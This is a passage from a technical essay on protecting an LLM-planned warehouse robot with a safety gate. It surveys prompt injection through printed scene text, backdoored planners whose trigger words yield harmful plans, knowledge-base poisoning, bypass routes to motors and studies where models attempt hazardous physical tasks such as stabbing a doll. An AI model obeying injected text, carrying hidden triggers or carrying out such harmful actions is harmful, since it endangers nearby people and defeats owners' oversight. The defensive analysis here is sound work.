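Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. A second call to the same model, which compared the plan with the original command, reduced it to 4.1% and 2.9%, respectively. Covering all the text in the image stopped every attack, but a warehouse robot often has to read labels.

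No robot moved in these trials, and newer models may behave differently. But each successful note led to a plan to put the wrong object in a basket or an object in the wrong basket. Neither action breaks a limit on speed, force or distance, so a gate that checked only those limits would presumably have approved all 1,105 plans.

The authority check is more useful here. *AuthGuard-R* labels every value with the source from which it entered the system. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can normally set a field such as the destination, so text from the camera can count as an observation but can't redirect a delivery. In a preliminary test, two planners followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The gate only had to compare each action with a signed mission, so how often the planners followed the injected change is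 more informative than the gate's perfect score.

A stranger who only wants to stop the robot is harder to counter, because the firewall would help the attacker by refusing more commands. The best response is probably to alert a person when the same warning keeps interrupting work.

An attacker can use sound to give commands or to interfere with sensors. Surve and colleagues cite work in which inaudible commands bypassed voice authentication. The warehouse robot avoids this problem because it takes typed requests. But Nagaraja and colleagues list attacks that use sound to falsify a sensor's measurement of how fast the robot is turning, and the gate may rely on that measurement. Comparing it with the wheel sensors' readings would expose a large discrepancy.

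### Attackers on the network

A network attacker is within radio range or has gained access to the warehouse's network. This adversary can read, alter, inject, repeat or block messages, and may want to drive the robot, stop it or learn the floor plan. The gate checks signatures, timestamps and one-time numbers to reject forged and repeated commands. It does not protect against eavesdropping, so messages also need encryption.

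Blocked messages matter most when the last command has no natural end. Moulard and colleagues recommend commands that tolerate a lost connection, such as "go to this position" instead of "move at this speed". If the connection drops, a robot given a position stops when it arrives, but one given a speed keeps driving unless a watchdog stops it.

Signatures also protect only the part of the route that they cover. If an attacker alters the planner's reply between the cloud and the warehouse server, the robot's computer will sign the resulting commands without detecting the change. The gate can then catch them only through its authority and physical checks.

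### Suppliers and the MuTRAP study

A supplier has access before the robot arrives, and so does anyone who tampers with the supplier's product on the way. Moulard and colleagues call a component trusted if the owner or vetted partners developed, built, tested and deployed it. Few warehouse owners could call a language model trusted under this definition. Either adversary can hide harmful behaviour in the product and activate it later for sabotage or theft.

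Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University demonstrated this with planners for household robots in *MuTRAP* (released in 2025 and presented at the IROS robotics conference in 2026). In the scenario, the robot uses a general language model on a central server, which the attacker can't tamper with. The robot's owner adapts the model to household work with a soft prompt, a small set of tuned numbers sent with every request. The attacker supplies the examples for this tuning or has access to the tuning process.

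The researchers contaminated a tenth of the examples so that certain trigger words would make the planner produce a harmful plan. They tested seven open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. When a request contained a trigger, the planner produced the full harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, it avoided harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time.

Ordinary acceptance tests would therefore have found little wrong. Al Nahian and colleagues ran harmless household plans from five of the models in a simulator, and each model's average success rate was slightly higher after the attack than before. Results for single tasks rose and fell considerably, so the increase is probably noise.

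Having many triggers normally makes a hidden behaviour easier to discover by accident. When 20 triggers were chosen as in earlier studies, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 40.3% of the time. With the team's own selection method, the figure was at most 1.6%, and the least reliable trigger still worked 98.1% of the time.

The team also ran a harmful plan on a real arm, which picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. They reported no success rate for this demonstration, and there was no gate between the planner and the arm. The attacker also needed a way to put the trigger in a request once the robot was in use. In a warehouse, that might require a second adversary, such as a user or possibly a stranger with the trigger printed on a carton, although the study tested triggers only in typed requests.

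Triggers can be physical as well as verbal. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* describes hidden behaviours that survive training and validation and then activate in response to an ordinary-looking object, a sign or a particular state of the surroundings. It also warns that a system which learns from experience may store the harmful outcome as a legitimate example.

The gate doesn't need to recognise a trigger. If the planner suddenly orders the arm to move towards a packer, the distance check responds as it would to any other such command. But an attacker who knew the operating envelope could train the planner to stay inside it, and then the task rules would have to catch the harm. A checker that reviews each step in light of earlier ones addresses part of this problem. Popular Science describes one such system, PROTEA, from the same university.

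A tampered scanner or gate processor is worse than a tampered planner, because it sits inside the trusted computing base. The gate can't protect against tampering by its own supplier, so the owner has to rely on signed software, source audits and inspection before installation.

### Insiders

An insider has credentials that the system accepts. A remote operator can steer the robot, and a maintenance engineer can change the limits or the keys. An outsider with a stolen password has the same abilities. The aim may be revenge, theft or sabotage for money.

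Mohan and colleagues recount an Australian case in which a former employee used stolen equipment to send radio commands to sewage facilities he had helped install. The incidents initially looked accidental, and investigators needed a lot of analysis to establish that a person was behind them. Because an insider knows what an ordinary malfunction looks like, a log that identifies the sender of each command is especially valuable.

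The gate can restrain an operator because the operator's steering commands pass through it. It offers little protection against an engineer who raises the speed limit, because it will then enforce the wrong limit. The warehouse could require two people to sign such changes, and the motor controller could have a maximum speed that no remote credential can raise. AuthGuard-R already varies the approval it requires according to the mission's risk.

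### Six crossings and three attack chains

In April 2026, Nagaraja and colleagues published a threat model that follows attacks through a whole system of a ground robot, a local server and a language model in the cloud. It sorts threats into three categories. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords, intercepted traffic and floods of requests. Adversarial threats are inputs that make a perception model misread the scene. Conversational threats are instructions that mislead the language model.

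The analysis looks for all three at six places where data crosses a trust boundary or otherwise influences the robot from outside:

| Crossing | What crosses it | Example of a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and local server | Requests and status reports | False status reports hide unsafe behaviour |
| Local server and cloud model | Prompts and plans | The server forwards an unsafe plan without checking it |
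| Fixed camera and local server | Video | An attacker substitutes another video feed |
| Outside services and the server or cloud model | Maps, documents and other data | A document contains an instruction for the model |
| Local server and robot | Commands, status reports and sensor data | An intruder repeats a command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Motion and sensor readings | A deceptive sign makes a route look clear |

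Different categories can involve the same communication link, even if separate security teams each protect one category. For example, the wireless link to the robot can carry an altered command, distorted sensor data and a picture of a misleading sign. Encrypting the link would stop an intruder from altering the command but would not block the picture of the sign.

Nagaraja and colleagues then trace three attack chains from an entry point to unsafe motion. The shortest starts with a harmful request. The user interface accepts it because its format is correct, and the server adds a scene description and its standing rules. The cloud model returns an unsafe plan, which the server turns into commands. The attack works only if the request gets in, the model produces an unsafe plan, and the system has no check that would catch it.

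They call the missing check a semantic firewall, a component that independently judges whether the model's plan is safe. Without one, safety depends entirely on the model's training, which the harmful request is designed to defeat. A gate on the robot does part of this check. It can refuse an excessive speed or a forbidden destination, but it may pass a plan whose danger depends on facts the gate doesn't have.

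Another chain begins with text on a sign in front of a fixed camera. Software converts the image into a written description of the scene, and the language model treats the sign's text in that description as an instruction. This can change the entire plan, whereas a misleading sign in an older vision system might cause one object to get the wrong label.

The chain that runs through an outside service would be the hardest for the owner to notice. A cloud model may query a knowledge base while planning. If an attacker has inserted a false statement there about the site's safety policy, the model may base its plan on that statement. The query runs on the provider's computers, so the warehouse server has no record of it and can't check what the model retrieved.

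An attack can also persist after the attacker has left. If the server saves the false statement in its working memory, later prompts may include it. The gate would still check each resulting command, but someone would have to find and delete the statement. Repeated similar refusals in the log would be a reason to look for one.

Nagaraja and colleagues cite published attacks for each chain and leave tests on a physical robot for future work, so the chains show what could happen but not how often. Their adversaries also differ from the warehouse's six. One is a person with sustained access to the robot who inserts a device between its camera and its computer. Their threat model excludes tampered models, so it would not cover the MuTRAP attack.

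### Is the planner faulty or hostile?

A fully compromised planner can send any command at any time. It can also record the gate's responses and use them to choose its next command. An attacker might gain this control through a tampered model or an intrusion at the cloud provider. Designers disagree about whether a gate should be built for such a planner or for one that only makes mistakes.

Control engineers have usually assumed that failures are accidental. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) tests the Simplex architecture with one vehicle following another. It explicitly assumes that there is no adversary and that the main controller fails at random. A safety controller that can't fail takes over when the vehicles get too close.

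Security researchers tend to assume stronger adversaries. AuthGuard-R allows for both the planner and the surrounding text being fully adversarial. Nagaraja and colleagues fall in between, since they expect the model's output to be wrong or influenced by an attacker but don't consider a model built to cause harm.

Whether we assume random errors or a hostile planner makes no difference for a single command that breaks a limit, but it matters when the rules have a gap. Suppose that one command in ten million falls into such a gap (an invented figure). At 100 commands a second, a planner with purely random errors would reach it about once every 28 hours of driving. A hostile planner that knew about the gap could use it immediately or wait until a packer was within reach.

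They also differ in what evidence the gate may use. A faulty planner might misjudge the weight of a bin, but a hostile one can report 2 kg for a 12 kg bin just when the extra braking distance matters. To guard against this, the gate has to measure the load itself or assume the heaviest permitted bin. The gate also can't accept a hostile planner's forecast that the aisle will be clear. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* describes a "predictive safety illusion", in which a compromised model serves as the safety checker and makes a dangerous action appear safe.

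Even a second language model may not be independent enough to check the planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) recommends separating the planner from the models that check it, partly because this reduces shared errors. But a checker from the same supplier could contain the same hidden behaviour, and a hostile planner could persuade a checker that reads its explanations.

Giving a detailed reason for each refusal helps a faulty planner correct its plan, but it also helps a hostile planner learn what the gate will allow. Attacks on RoboGuard, for example, succeeded more often when the attacker could see its internal state.

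The main argument for the weaker assumption is that a gate built against a hostile planner needs its own sensors and protected hardware, and may have to do without remote updates, as Mohan and colleagues' design does. Their design also detects intrusions from changes as small as 0.6 microseconds in the control program's running time. This works because simple control software takes a predictable time to run, so it would be hard to apply to a language model whose replies vary in length.

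Everyday work is also likely to be slower, with more false stops. Somebody has to write a narrow permission for each mission, and the gate has to ignore useful information from the planner. The planner's vision system may be the only component that recognises a fragile load. Without that information, the gate must either treat every load as fragile or risk breaking some.

MuTRAP shows how a planner can pass ordinary tests while an attacker retains a way to control it. An owner could therefore install a hostile planner without suspecting it, so the owner's belief that the planner is safe isn't a safeguard.

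For the warehouse robot, it seems best to treat the planner as hostile wherever a person could get hurt. The robot already has much of what this requires, including a separate gate processor and a laser scanner inside the innermost trust boundary. Where only goods or schedules are at risk, the weaker assumption is probably enough. The gate could accept the planner's report that a load is fragile if the report only made the limits stricter. It could also give the planner a brief reason for each refusal and log the details for the engineers.

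### Ranking the adversaries

The warehouse's designers can't protect it equally against every adversary, so they need a ranking. The ROS 2 draft adds up five scores for each threat, but the total can hide the risk of physical harm. Listening to a channel between the robot's components gets 14 points out of 15 and hijacking the robot's long-range link gets 10, but of the two, the draft marks only the hijacking as a threat to physical safety.

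A simpler method for a gate is to rate each attack's likelihood and physical harm from 1 to 3 and multiply the two ratings. For likelihood, 1 means the attack takes rare access or long preparation, 2 means it takes some skill, some preparation or a stolen password, and 3 means a person with everyday access could carry it out. For harm, 1 means delay or misplaced goods, 2 means damage or a minor injury, and 3 means a serious injury. Rating harm again on the assumption that the gate works shows which risks remain.

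The ratings below are illustrative judgements for the warehouse robot. The supplier in the table has tampered with the planner, not with the gate.

| Adversary | Likelihood | Harm without gate | Score without gate | Harm with gate | Score with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful user | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Stranger with printed text | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Network attacker | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
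| Supplier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Insider who can change limits | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Planner under lasting outside control | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Without a gate, the harmful user ranks first, because every worker can type a request and the planner might order any speed. A gate limits that user to causing little more than delays, which lowers the score from 9 to 3. The insider's score stays at 6, because someone with an engineer's stolen password can still loosen the limits that protect the packers. The next protection to add is therefore a second signature on changes to the limits. If it reduced the likelihood to 1, the insider's score would fall to 3.

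The supplier and the compromised planner keep a harm rating of 2 because they can choose the most harmful of the permitted commands, such as leaving a heavy bin on the edge of a shelf. Their rows partly overlap because tampering with a model is one way to take control of the planner, so adding the two scores would double-count that overlap.

The likelihood ratings are the weakest part of the table. Surve and colleagues found no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoid robots as of August 2025, although researchers have reported vulnerabilities in several robots. With so few incidents to count, the ratings have to be based on how much access and skill an attack requires.

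Surve and colleagues tested their own, much larger scoring system with Monte Carlo analysis, which recalculates a result many times with randomly varied inputs. The designers can do a rougher version for the warehouse by hand. If they raise the stranger's likelihood to 3, the stranger scores 3 with the gate in place, and the insider still ranks first. If they lower the insider's likelihood to 1, the insider ties with the harmful user, so they should check how many people hold an engineer's password before relying on the ranking.

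## Which faults must the gate catch when nobody is attacking?

The warehouse robot can hurt the packer even when nobody is attacking it. The planner may misread the scene or carry out a request it should reject. A program may send a speed in the wrong unit, a sensor may fail, a message may arrive out of order, or the planner or the gate itself may crash. Engineers have two established ways to list such faults.

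### Part by part, or command by command

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through the machine and writes down how each part can fail, what the failure would do to the robot and how anyone would notice. In a common version, the analyst scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores.

The laser scanner that measures distances for the gate can go silent, or it can freeze and keep sending its last reading. In an invented example, a silent scanner might score 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 1 for difficulty of detection, because missing data are easy to notice. A frozen scanner might be just as severe and less frequent (2), but much harder to detect (8). Multiplying the three scores gives 36 for the silent scanner and 144 for the frozen one, so the designers should deal with the frozen scanner first.

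Fault frequencies should come from records where they exist. In September 2026 Robocurve, a company that tests robot safety, reported 300 trials with a pair of arms that list at $2,999 each. Twenty-five of the trials ended because an arm overheated, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. An analyst whose robot had similar arms would score overheating high for frequency.

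FMEA can miss accidents in which every part works. If the planner orders 1.0 m/s because nobody told it about the packer, the radio, the wheels and the motor controller all do their jobs. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead. The analyst asks when a command would be unsafe to give, unsafe to withhold, unsafe because of its timing or order, and unsafe because it ends too soon or lasts too long. For the command "forward at 1.0 m/s" in aisle 4, the answers might look like this:

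| The command is | Unsafe example | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given | A packer is crouching two metres ahead | The distance check reduces the speed |
| Withheld | The robot has stopped in front of a fire exit and nothing tells it to move on | An alert to a person, and a rule against stopping there |
| Mistimed | The command arrives before the arm has folded | A task rule that checks the arm's position first |
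| Held too long | The robot reaches the shelf, but the next command never comes | Permission to move that expires |

A gate is least able to help with a withheld command, because it can only refuse or alter commands it receives. Its own refusals also withhold commands, and a refusal can leave the robot somewhere dangerous. An analyst should therefore apply the same four questions to the gate's verdicts.

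### A planner that misreads the scene

Even strong models have trouble working out where things are. In a test of robot arms in *RoboTeam* (2026), with the same software tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 0.3% of its grasps when it received the objects' true positions and 23% when it had to find them in camera images. In the warehouse, a failed grasp might pull a bin off its shelf. The gate can't correct the planner's estimate of where the bin is, but it can limit the force when the gripper meets something unexpected.

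A model may also continue with its usual action after a change in the scene has made that action dangerous. *EnvTrap* (2026) found this in several models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. The study describes how attackers could exploit this by rearranging a scene, but a colleague who leaves a ladder in the aisle can cause the same failure by accident. Adding a safety module trained to account for consequences reduced the rate of such failures by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 on physical robots.

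The gate's distance check already covers the worst of these mistakes. It uses the laser scanner, so the robot slows down for the packer even if the planner has misclassified the packer as a stack of cartons. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for this kind of separation, with zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter whatever the model outputs.

### A planner that obeys a hazardous request

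A worker in a hurry might ask the robot to put a carton of aerosol cans on a heater. The worker means no harm, and the robot could do it without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance.

Language models usually refuse to explain how to cause physical harm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same models still refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on how they controlled it.

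With the same written list of objects in both settings, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but never when they were moving the arms, so missing information doesn't explain the fall in refusals.

Six of the models also controlled a real robot, and the transcripts show several kinds of mistake. Most often, the model misidentified the object, as when two models described the doll as a bag. In other trials, the model named the object but missed the consequence. None of the 174 runs that complied with the burner task mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these hazards in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll and stabbed it anyway. Better cameras would help only where the model misidentified the object.

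*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with a low-cost robot arm. Each of three instructions would put something harmful where a child or a pet would find it: vitamin tablets in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter, and a knife in the toy basket. Over five trials of each instruction, the model never refused. It attempted the harm in all 15 trials and completed it in four (27%). The other 11 failed because the arm couldn't manage the task, so a more capable robot would probably have done more damage.

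The safety checks in the software around the model only limited movements that were too fast or out of bounds. This made the software similar to a gate with an operating envelope but no task rules, and it stopped none of the hazardous trials. The model could also end a trial by declaring the goal impossible. It did this after every failed attempt, each time because of trouble with the handling rather than the danger.

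Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones, such as putting gummy snacks in the bowl. Running this check before the robot's first motion would have stopped every hazardous trial.

Longer deliberation doesn't seem to explain the difference. The model used a median of 35 reasoning tokens before its first movement and 39 when it answered the question from text alone. But during the trials it wrote mainly about grasping and joint positions, and only 3 of its 464 calls mentioned the harm.

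The result is promising but narrow. Grover ran the check on recorded images rather than in a working robot, and only at the start of a task, so it might miss a hazard that appears halfway through. With only fifteen trials, the confidence bounds are also wide. Each instruction named both the object and the place, which made the danger easy to recognise. The models in Sun and colleagues' study failed to refuse the burner task in more than a quarter of text samples even with the objects named, so a similar check might miss the aerosol cans on the heater. A direct question might still do better than their text prompts, which were requests for a plan.

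For the warehouse robot, the check costs one additional model call per request and seems worth having.

### Blurred cameras

Dirt on a lens can make refusals less likely. Robocurve examined this in RoboSpoof, a 900-trial study it published in November 2026 under the title *You Can't See Everything*, according to a company post that appears in ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). Five models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) took turns controlling a pair of real robot arms, using three cameras to see. A model should refuse all five tasks in the study, which included lowering a power strip into water and making somebody a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach.

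Arab48 reported that each model was given each task 12 times with clear images, 12 with blurred images and 12 with altered images. The altered images made the danger look harmless, for example by showing an apple in place of a baby doll. The models attempted the hazardous tasks in 81 of 300 trials with clear images (27%), 263 with blurred images (about 88%) and 291 with altered images (97%).

Dust or poor light can blur the camera images without an attacker, whereas deliberately altering them requires access to the camera feed. When the images were blurred, Gemini attempted 45% of the tasks and the other four models attempted 97% to 100% (Antipov, 2026, *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*).

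These rates measure attempts, as judged by another model, not injuries. The bottles were empty and the power strip was not live. The 27% figure is not a general rate for clear images, since the models in Sun and colleagues' study attempted far more of a similar set of tasks. RoboSpoof ran its models at their highest reasoning settings and used some different tasks, which may explain the gap.

In the blurred trials, the doll the model was told to stab looked like a smudge, and in most of them the model went ahead without establishing what it was. Robocurve's researchers want robots to stop when they lack information, even if the user insists. All 900 trials used hazardous tasks, so they don't measure how often such a rule would interrupt harmless work.

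The warehouse gate could apply a simple version without interpreting the picture. A short program on the robot's ordinary computer can measure an image's sharpness by how abruptly the brightness changes at edges. The gate would then block the arm from picking anything up while the image is blurred or the measurement is missing. An intruder on that computer could fake the measurement, but this check is meant to detect dust, not attacks.

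### Wrong units and frames

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. A robot's programs can make the same kind of mistake. If a planner sends a speed of 30 centimetres per second and the gate reads it as 30 metres per second, the operating envelope catches the error. Smaller errors can pass. If a command for 1.0 foot per second is read as 1.0 metre per second, the robot drives down an empty aisle at more than three times the intended speed without breaking any limit. The format check should therefore refuse any command that contains a number without a unit.

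A coordinate frame is the origin and axes from which a program measures positions. "Half a metre forward" can mean different places in the arm's frame and the warehouse map's frame. Each command should specify its frame, and the gate should convert the target into its own frame before checking it against the limits. The gate can also compare the command with wheel sensor readings, and should stop the robot if it rolls backwards after a command to drive forwards.

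A capable planner can hide such faults. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that when the camera image was mirrored, GPT-6 Astra worked out which arm was really beside the scissors and switched arms. With the image upside down, it succeeded in all eight layouts tested. The warehouse could therefore pass its acceptance tests with a camera mounted upside down and discover the mistake only after changing planners.

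### Failed sensors and disordered messages

A fail-closed gate can cope with a sensor that goes silent, but it may miss one that freezes, because a frozen sensor keeps sending plausible readings. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested two robot control models, π0.5 and GR00T, with black and frozen camera images and found that the two faults cause different physical failures. Measures that improved task success did not consistently reduce the physical risk. A planner that still finishes its deliveries after a camera fault may therefore be moving the robot dangerously.

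The gate can require its own laser scanner to send a counter that increases with each scan. It can also check the scanner's readings against the wheel sensors. If the wheel sensors measure 1.0 m/s, the end of the aisle should get ten centimetres closer every tenth of a second. If the distance stays the same, the scanner or the wheel sensors must be wrong.

Radio links lose and reorder messages. Suppose the remote operator's console sends command 56, "forward at 1.0 m/s", and then command 57, "forward at 0.3 m/s", but 57 arrives first. When 56 arrives, its signature is valid, it is only 80 milliseconds old and its number is new to the gate. It would pass the freshness check described earlier, and the robot would speed up just after the operator had slowed it down. To prevent this, the gate should refuse any command with a lower number than the last one it accepted from the same sender.

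Numbering can't recover a lost message, such as a "stop" that the radio drops, so permission to move still has to expire.

### Crashes and the heartbeat watchdog

If the cloud planner crashes, the robot finishes its current step and receives no others. A program that hangs can be worse, because the robot's computer might get stuck in a loop and repeat "forward at 1.0 m/s", with new timestamps and valid signatures, long after the planner's last decision. The gate can limit this by giving each step a deadline, such as the time the drive should take plus a small margin.

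If the gate crashes, it can't block commands, so the motor controller has to fail closed instead. While the gate is working, it sends the controller a regular message called a heartbeat. Each heartbeat restarts the controller's watchdog timer, and the robot goes to its safe state if the timer runs out.

Suppose that the designers set the timeout to 200 milliseconds, instead of the 0.1 s in the earlier example of an expiring approval. If the gate crashes just after a heartbeat, a robot driving at 1.0 m/s travels 0.2 m before it begins to stop. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 0.25 m, for a total of 0.45 m. The gate could crash at any moment, so its distance check should always allow for this. With a packer walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s for the 0.7 s it takes to stop, the necessary distance rises from 1.75 m to 2.0 m:

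0.45 + 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.0

A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels before it stops, but causes more false stops. If the gate sends a heartbeat every 60 ms, a 200 ms timeout stops the robot after three missed heartbeats in a row, while a 100 ms timeout stops it after one. A wire inside the robot rarely loses messages, so the short timeout may be acceptable there. A watchdog on the radio link would need a longer one.

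The part of the gate that checks commands should also send the heartbeat. If a separate routine sends it, the heartbeat may continue after the checks have stopped working.

The watchdog also needs its own hardware. According to its documentation, Beam Bots, a software framework for robots, can switch off a motor after the program controlling it has crashed, but not if the whole runtime system crashes. Even when the runtime system works, the framework guarantees no maximum stopping time. Each shutdown routine has five seconds to finish before the framework reports an error, and in that time a robot still moving at 1.0 m/s would travel five metres. For robots near people, the documentation recommends additional hardware, such as a microcontroller that cuts the power when heartbeats stop and a stop button that needs no software.

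### Choosing the safe state

Cutting the power doesn't make every robot safe. The machinery safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 removes it after a controlled stop, and category 2 leaves it on after a controlled stop.

A wheeled base stays upright without power, so a category 1 stop usually suits it. Brakes that close when the power fails keep it from rolling down a ramp.

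When an arm holding a bin loses power, any joint without a brake sinks under the weight, and a suction gripper drops the bin. Holding the bin safely may therefore require a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. But if the arm has pinned the packer against a shelf, holding still prolongs the injury, and the arm should release the pressure slowly. The right response depends on the forces in the joints when the fault occurs.

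A walking robot uses its motors constantly to stay upright. If the watchdog cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Some of these robots weigh nearly 90 kg, and the German company Neura Robotics designs its robots to fold up if their joints fail, according to 24tv.ua's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача*. Invariant gives a controlled crouch as an example of a safe stop. Crouching takes power and a working balance controller, so the watchdog has to start a movement instead of just cutting the power.

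The motor controller also needs an instruction for which safe state to use if the gate crashes. In a version of Invariant adapted from the robot software for laboratory synthesis, each signed heartbeat contains a sequence number, a time, a timeout and the action to take if no other heartbeat follows. The warehouse gate could use this format to specify "brake and cut the power" while the arm is empty and "brake and keep the gripper shut" as soon as the arm lifts a bin.

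## How could a command reach the motors without being checked?

A gate can stop only the commands that reach it, and even careful designs tend to assume that every command does. The proofs for *AuthGuard-R* assume that no adversary can inject a command after the gate or alter the low-level controller. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an excavator and assumes that nothing else can send commands to the excavator's actuators. Whoever installs a gate needs a mediation audit to find out whether commands can bypass it on the actual robot.

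### The mediation audit

The audit starts at the motor controllers and works backwards. An engineer who started at the planner would follow the intended route and could easily miss the others. There are four steps:

1. List every connection into each motor controller, including sockets that nobody normally uses.
2. For each connection, list the components that can send something over it.
3. For each component, list who can operate it, reprogram it or replace its credentials.
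4. For each resulting route, find the point where it passes the gate.

An ordinary data-flow diagram may be too coarse to show an unchecked route to the motors. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one boundary around the robot's sensors, computer and controller, so a second route from the computer to the motors would not cross that boundary.

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) say the list of routes should include updates, recovery procedures, overrides, debug facilities and alternative interfaces as well as the normal workflow. They also distinguish two kinds of failure, and the audit has to look for both. In a bypass, the motion happens by a route that avoids the check. In improper mediation, the command goes through the check, but somebody has disabled the check, misconfigured it or made it accept inputs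 it should reject. A refusal in the gate's log proves little about what the robot did, because the same motion may have happened by another route.

On the warehouse robot's drawings, every command goes from the robot's computer to the gate and then over the motor bus, a shared cable, to the wheel and arm controllers. Suppose that an engineer opens the robot and finds more than the drawings show (an invented case, but each item is of a common type):

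| What can cause motion | Route to the motors | Does it pass the gate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Server, wireless link, robot's computer | Yes |
| Remote operator | Wireless link, robot's computer | Yes |
| Joystick program left over from commissioning | Spare cable from the robot's computer to the motor bus | No |
| Arm manufacturer's support staff | Cellular modem attached to the arm's controller | No |
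| Engineer's laptop | Service socket on the motor bus | No |
| Maintenance switch | Makes the motor controllers accept unapproved commands | No |
| Update program | Replaces the motor controllers' software | No |
| Anyone who can change the gate's limits or use its key | Through the gate | Yes, but the check no longer protects anyone |

The engineer can test the list by lifting the wheels off the floor, switching off the gate and trying each route. If a wheel turns, that route is open. If no wheel turns, that is weaker evidence that the route is closed, because some routes open only in a certain mode or after an update. Wu and colleagues also don't claim that their method finds every hidden power.

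### A second publisher on the robot's network

Programs in ROS 2 exchange messages over named channels called topics. By default, ROS 2 doesn't check who publishes to a topic, so any program on the network can send drive commands. Even without an attacker, if the joystick program restarts by accident, the wheels may receive its commands in between commands from the gate.

A command can reach the motors unchecked if the firewall guards only one topic. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, connect language models to ROS 2 robots through a checking layer. They found that a layer that only limits speeds leaves the model other ways to act, such as publishing to a different command topic or changing a stored parameter. ROSClaw therefore blocks everything that isn't on an approved list. On their wheeled test robot, the model could publish drive speeds, send navigation goals and read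 certain sensors, but could not call services or write parameters.

ROSClaw's guarantee covers only requests that pass through it, so another program on the network could still publish drive commands. When the model sends a navigation goal, ROSClaw checks the goal but not the speeds the navigation software then chooses. A gate should therefore come after the navigation software, as it does in the warehouse robot.

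The best countermeasure against the joystick program is to remove the spare cable. The robot's computer can then reach the motor bus only through the gate, whatever programs it runs.

### Remote operation and vendor clouds

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (April 2026) describes a fleet of robot lawnmowers that all used the same built-in password for the manufacturer's message server. Starting from one mower, researchers found 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The underlying study (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity AI*) adds that the mower had its own cellular modem, which bypassed the security controls on the owner's network.

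A gate on each mower's computer would probably have helped the rest of the fleet. The researchers could send those mowers commands through the message server but did not yet control their computers. A gate that required the owner's signature could have refused the commands, and its speed limits would have applied in any case. It would not have protected the mower they started from, because an open debug service gave them root access (unlimited rights) on that mower's computer, and anyone with root access can switch off the gate.

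Each robot should have its own credential, which should permit it to use only its own topics. Strands Labs' *Security considerations*, guidance for a software kit that lets AI agents control robots, explains that if a cloud router verifies certificates but doesn't restrict topics, someone with one stolen certificate can command the whole fleet. In the warehouse, the manufacturer's support staff should send their commands to the gate, as the remote operator does. The owner should move the support staff's modem to the robot's ordinary computer or remove it.

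The study also bears on the earlier ranking of adversaries, which gave the network attacker a likelihood of 2 because the attack takes some skill. An AI tool, guided by people and starting with only the product names, found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it worked three to five times faster than experts, though they didn't measure this under controlled conditions. If such tools raise the likelihood to 3, the network attacker's score with the gate in place rises only from 2 to 3. But that score assumes the attacker has to go through the gate. If even one route bypasses it, the harm rating returns to 3 and the score rises to 9, above the insider's 6.

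### Service and debug interfaces

Engineers need ways to configure and repair a robot, and these often give more access than its normal controls. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-35027* (NVD, 2025) describes a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1, that could let an attacker run commands as root. The flaw affected several models because they share a code base. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists Go2 versions up to 1.1.8 and G1 versions up to 1.4.4 as affected.

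A flaw with a similar effect appeared in industrial arms in May 2026. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) warns that anyone who could reach a particular network service in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's arms, could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The flaw was exploitable only if the owner had enabled the service, and a company firewall would normally block access from the internet. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and reported no known public exploitation.

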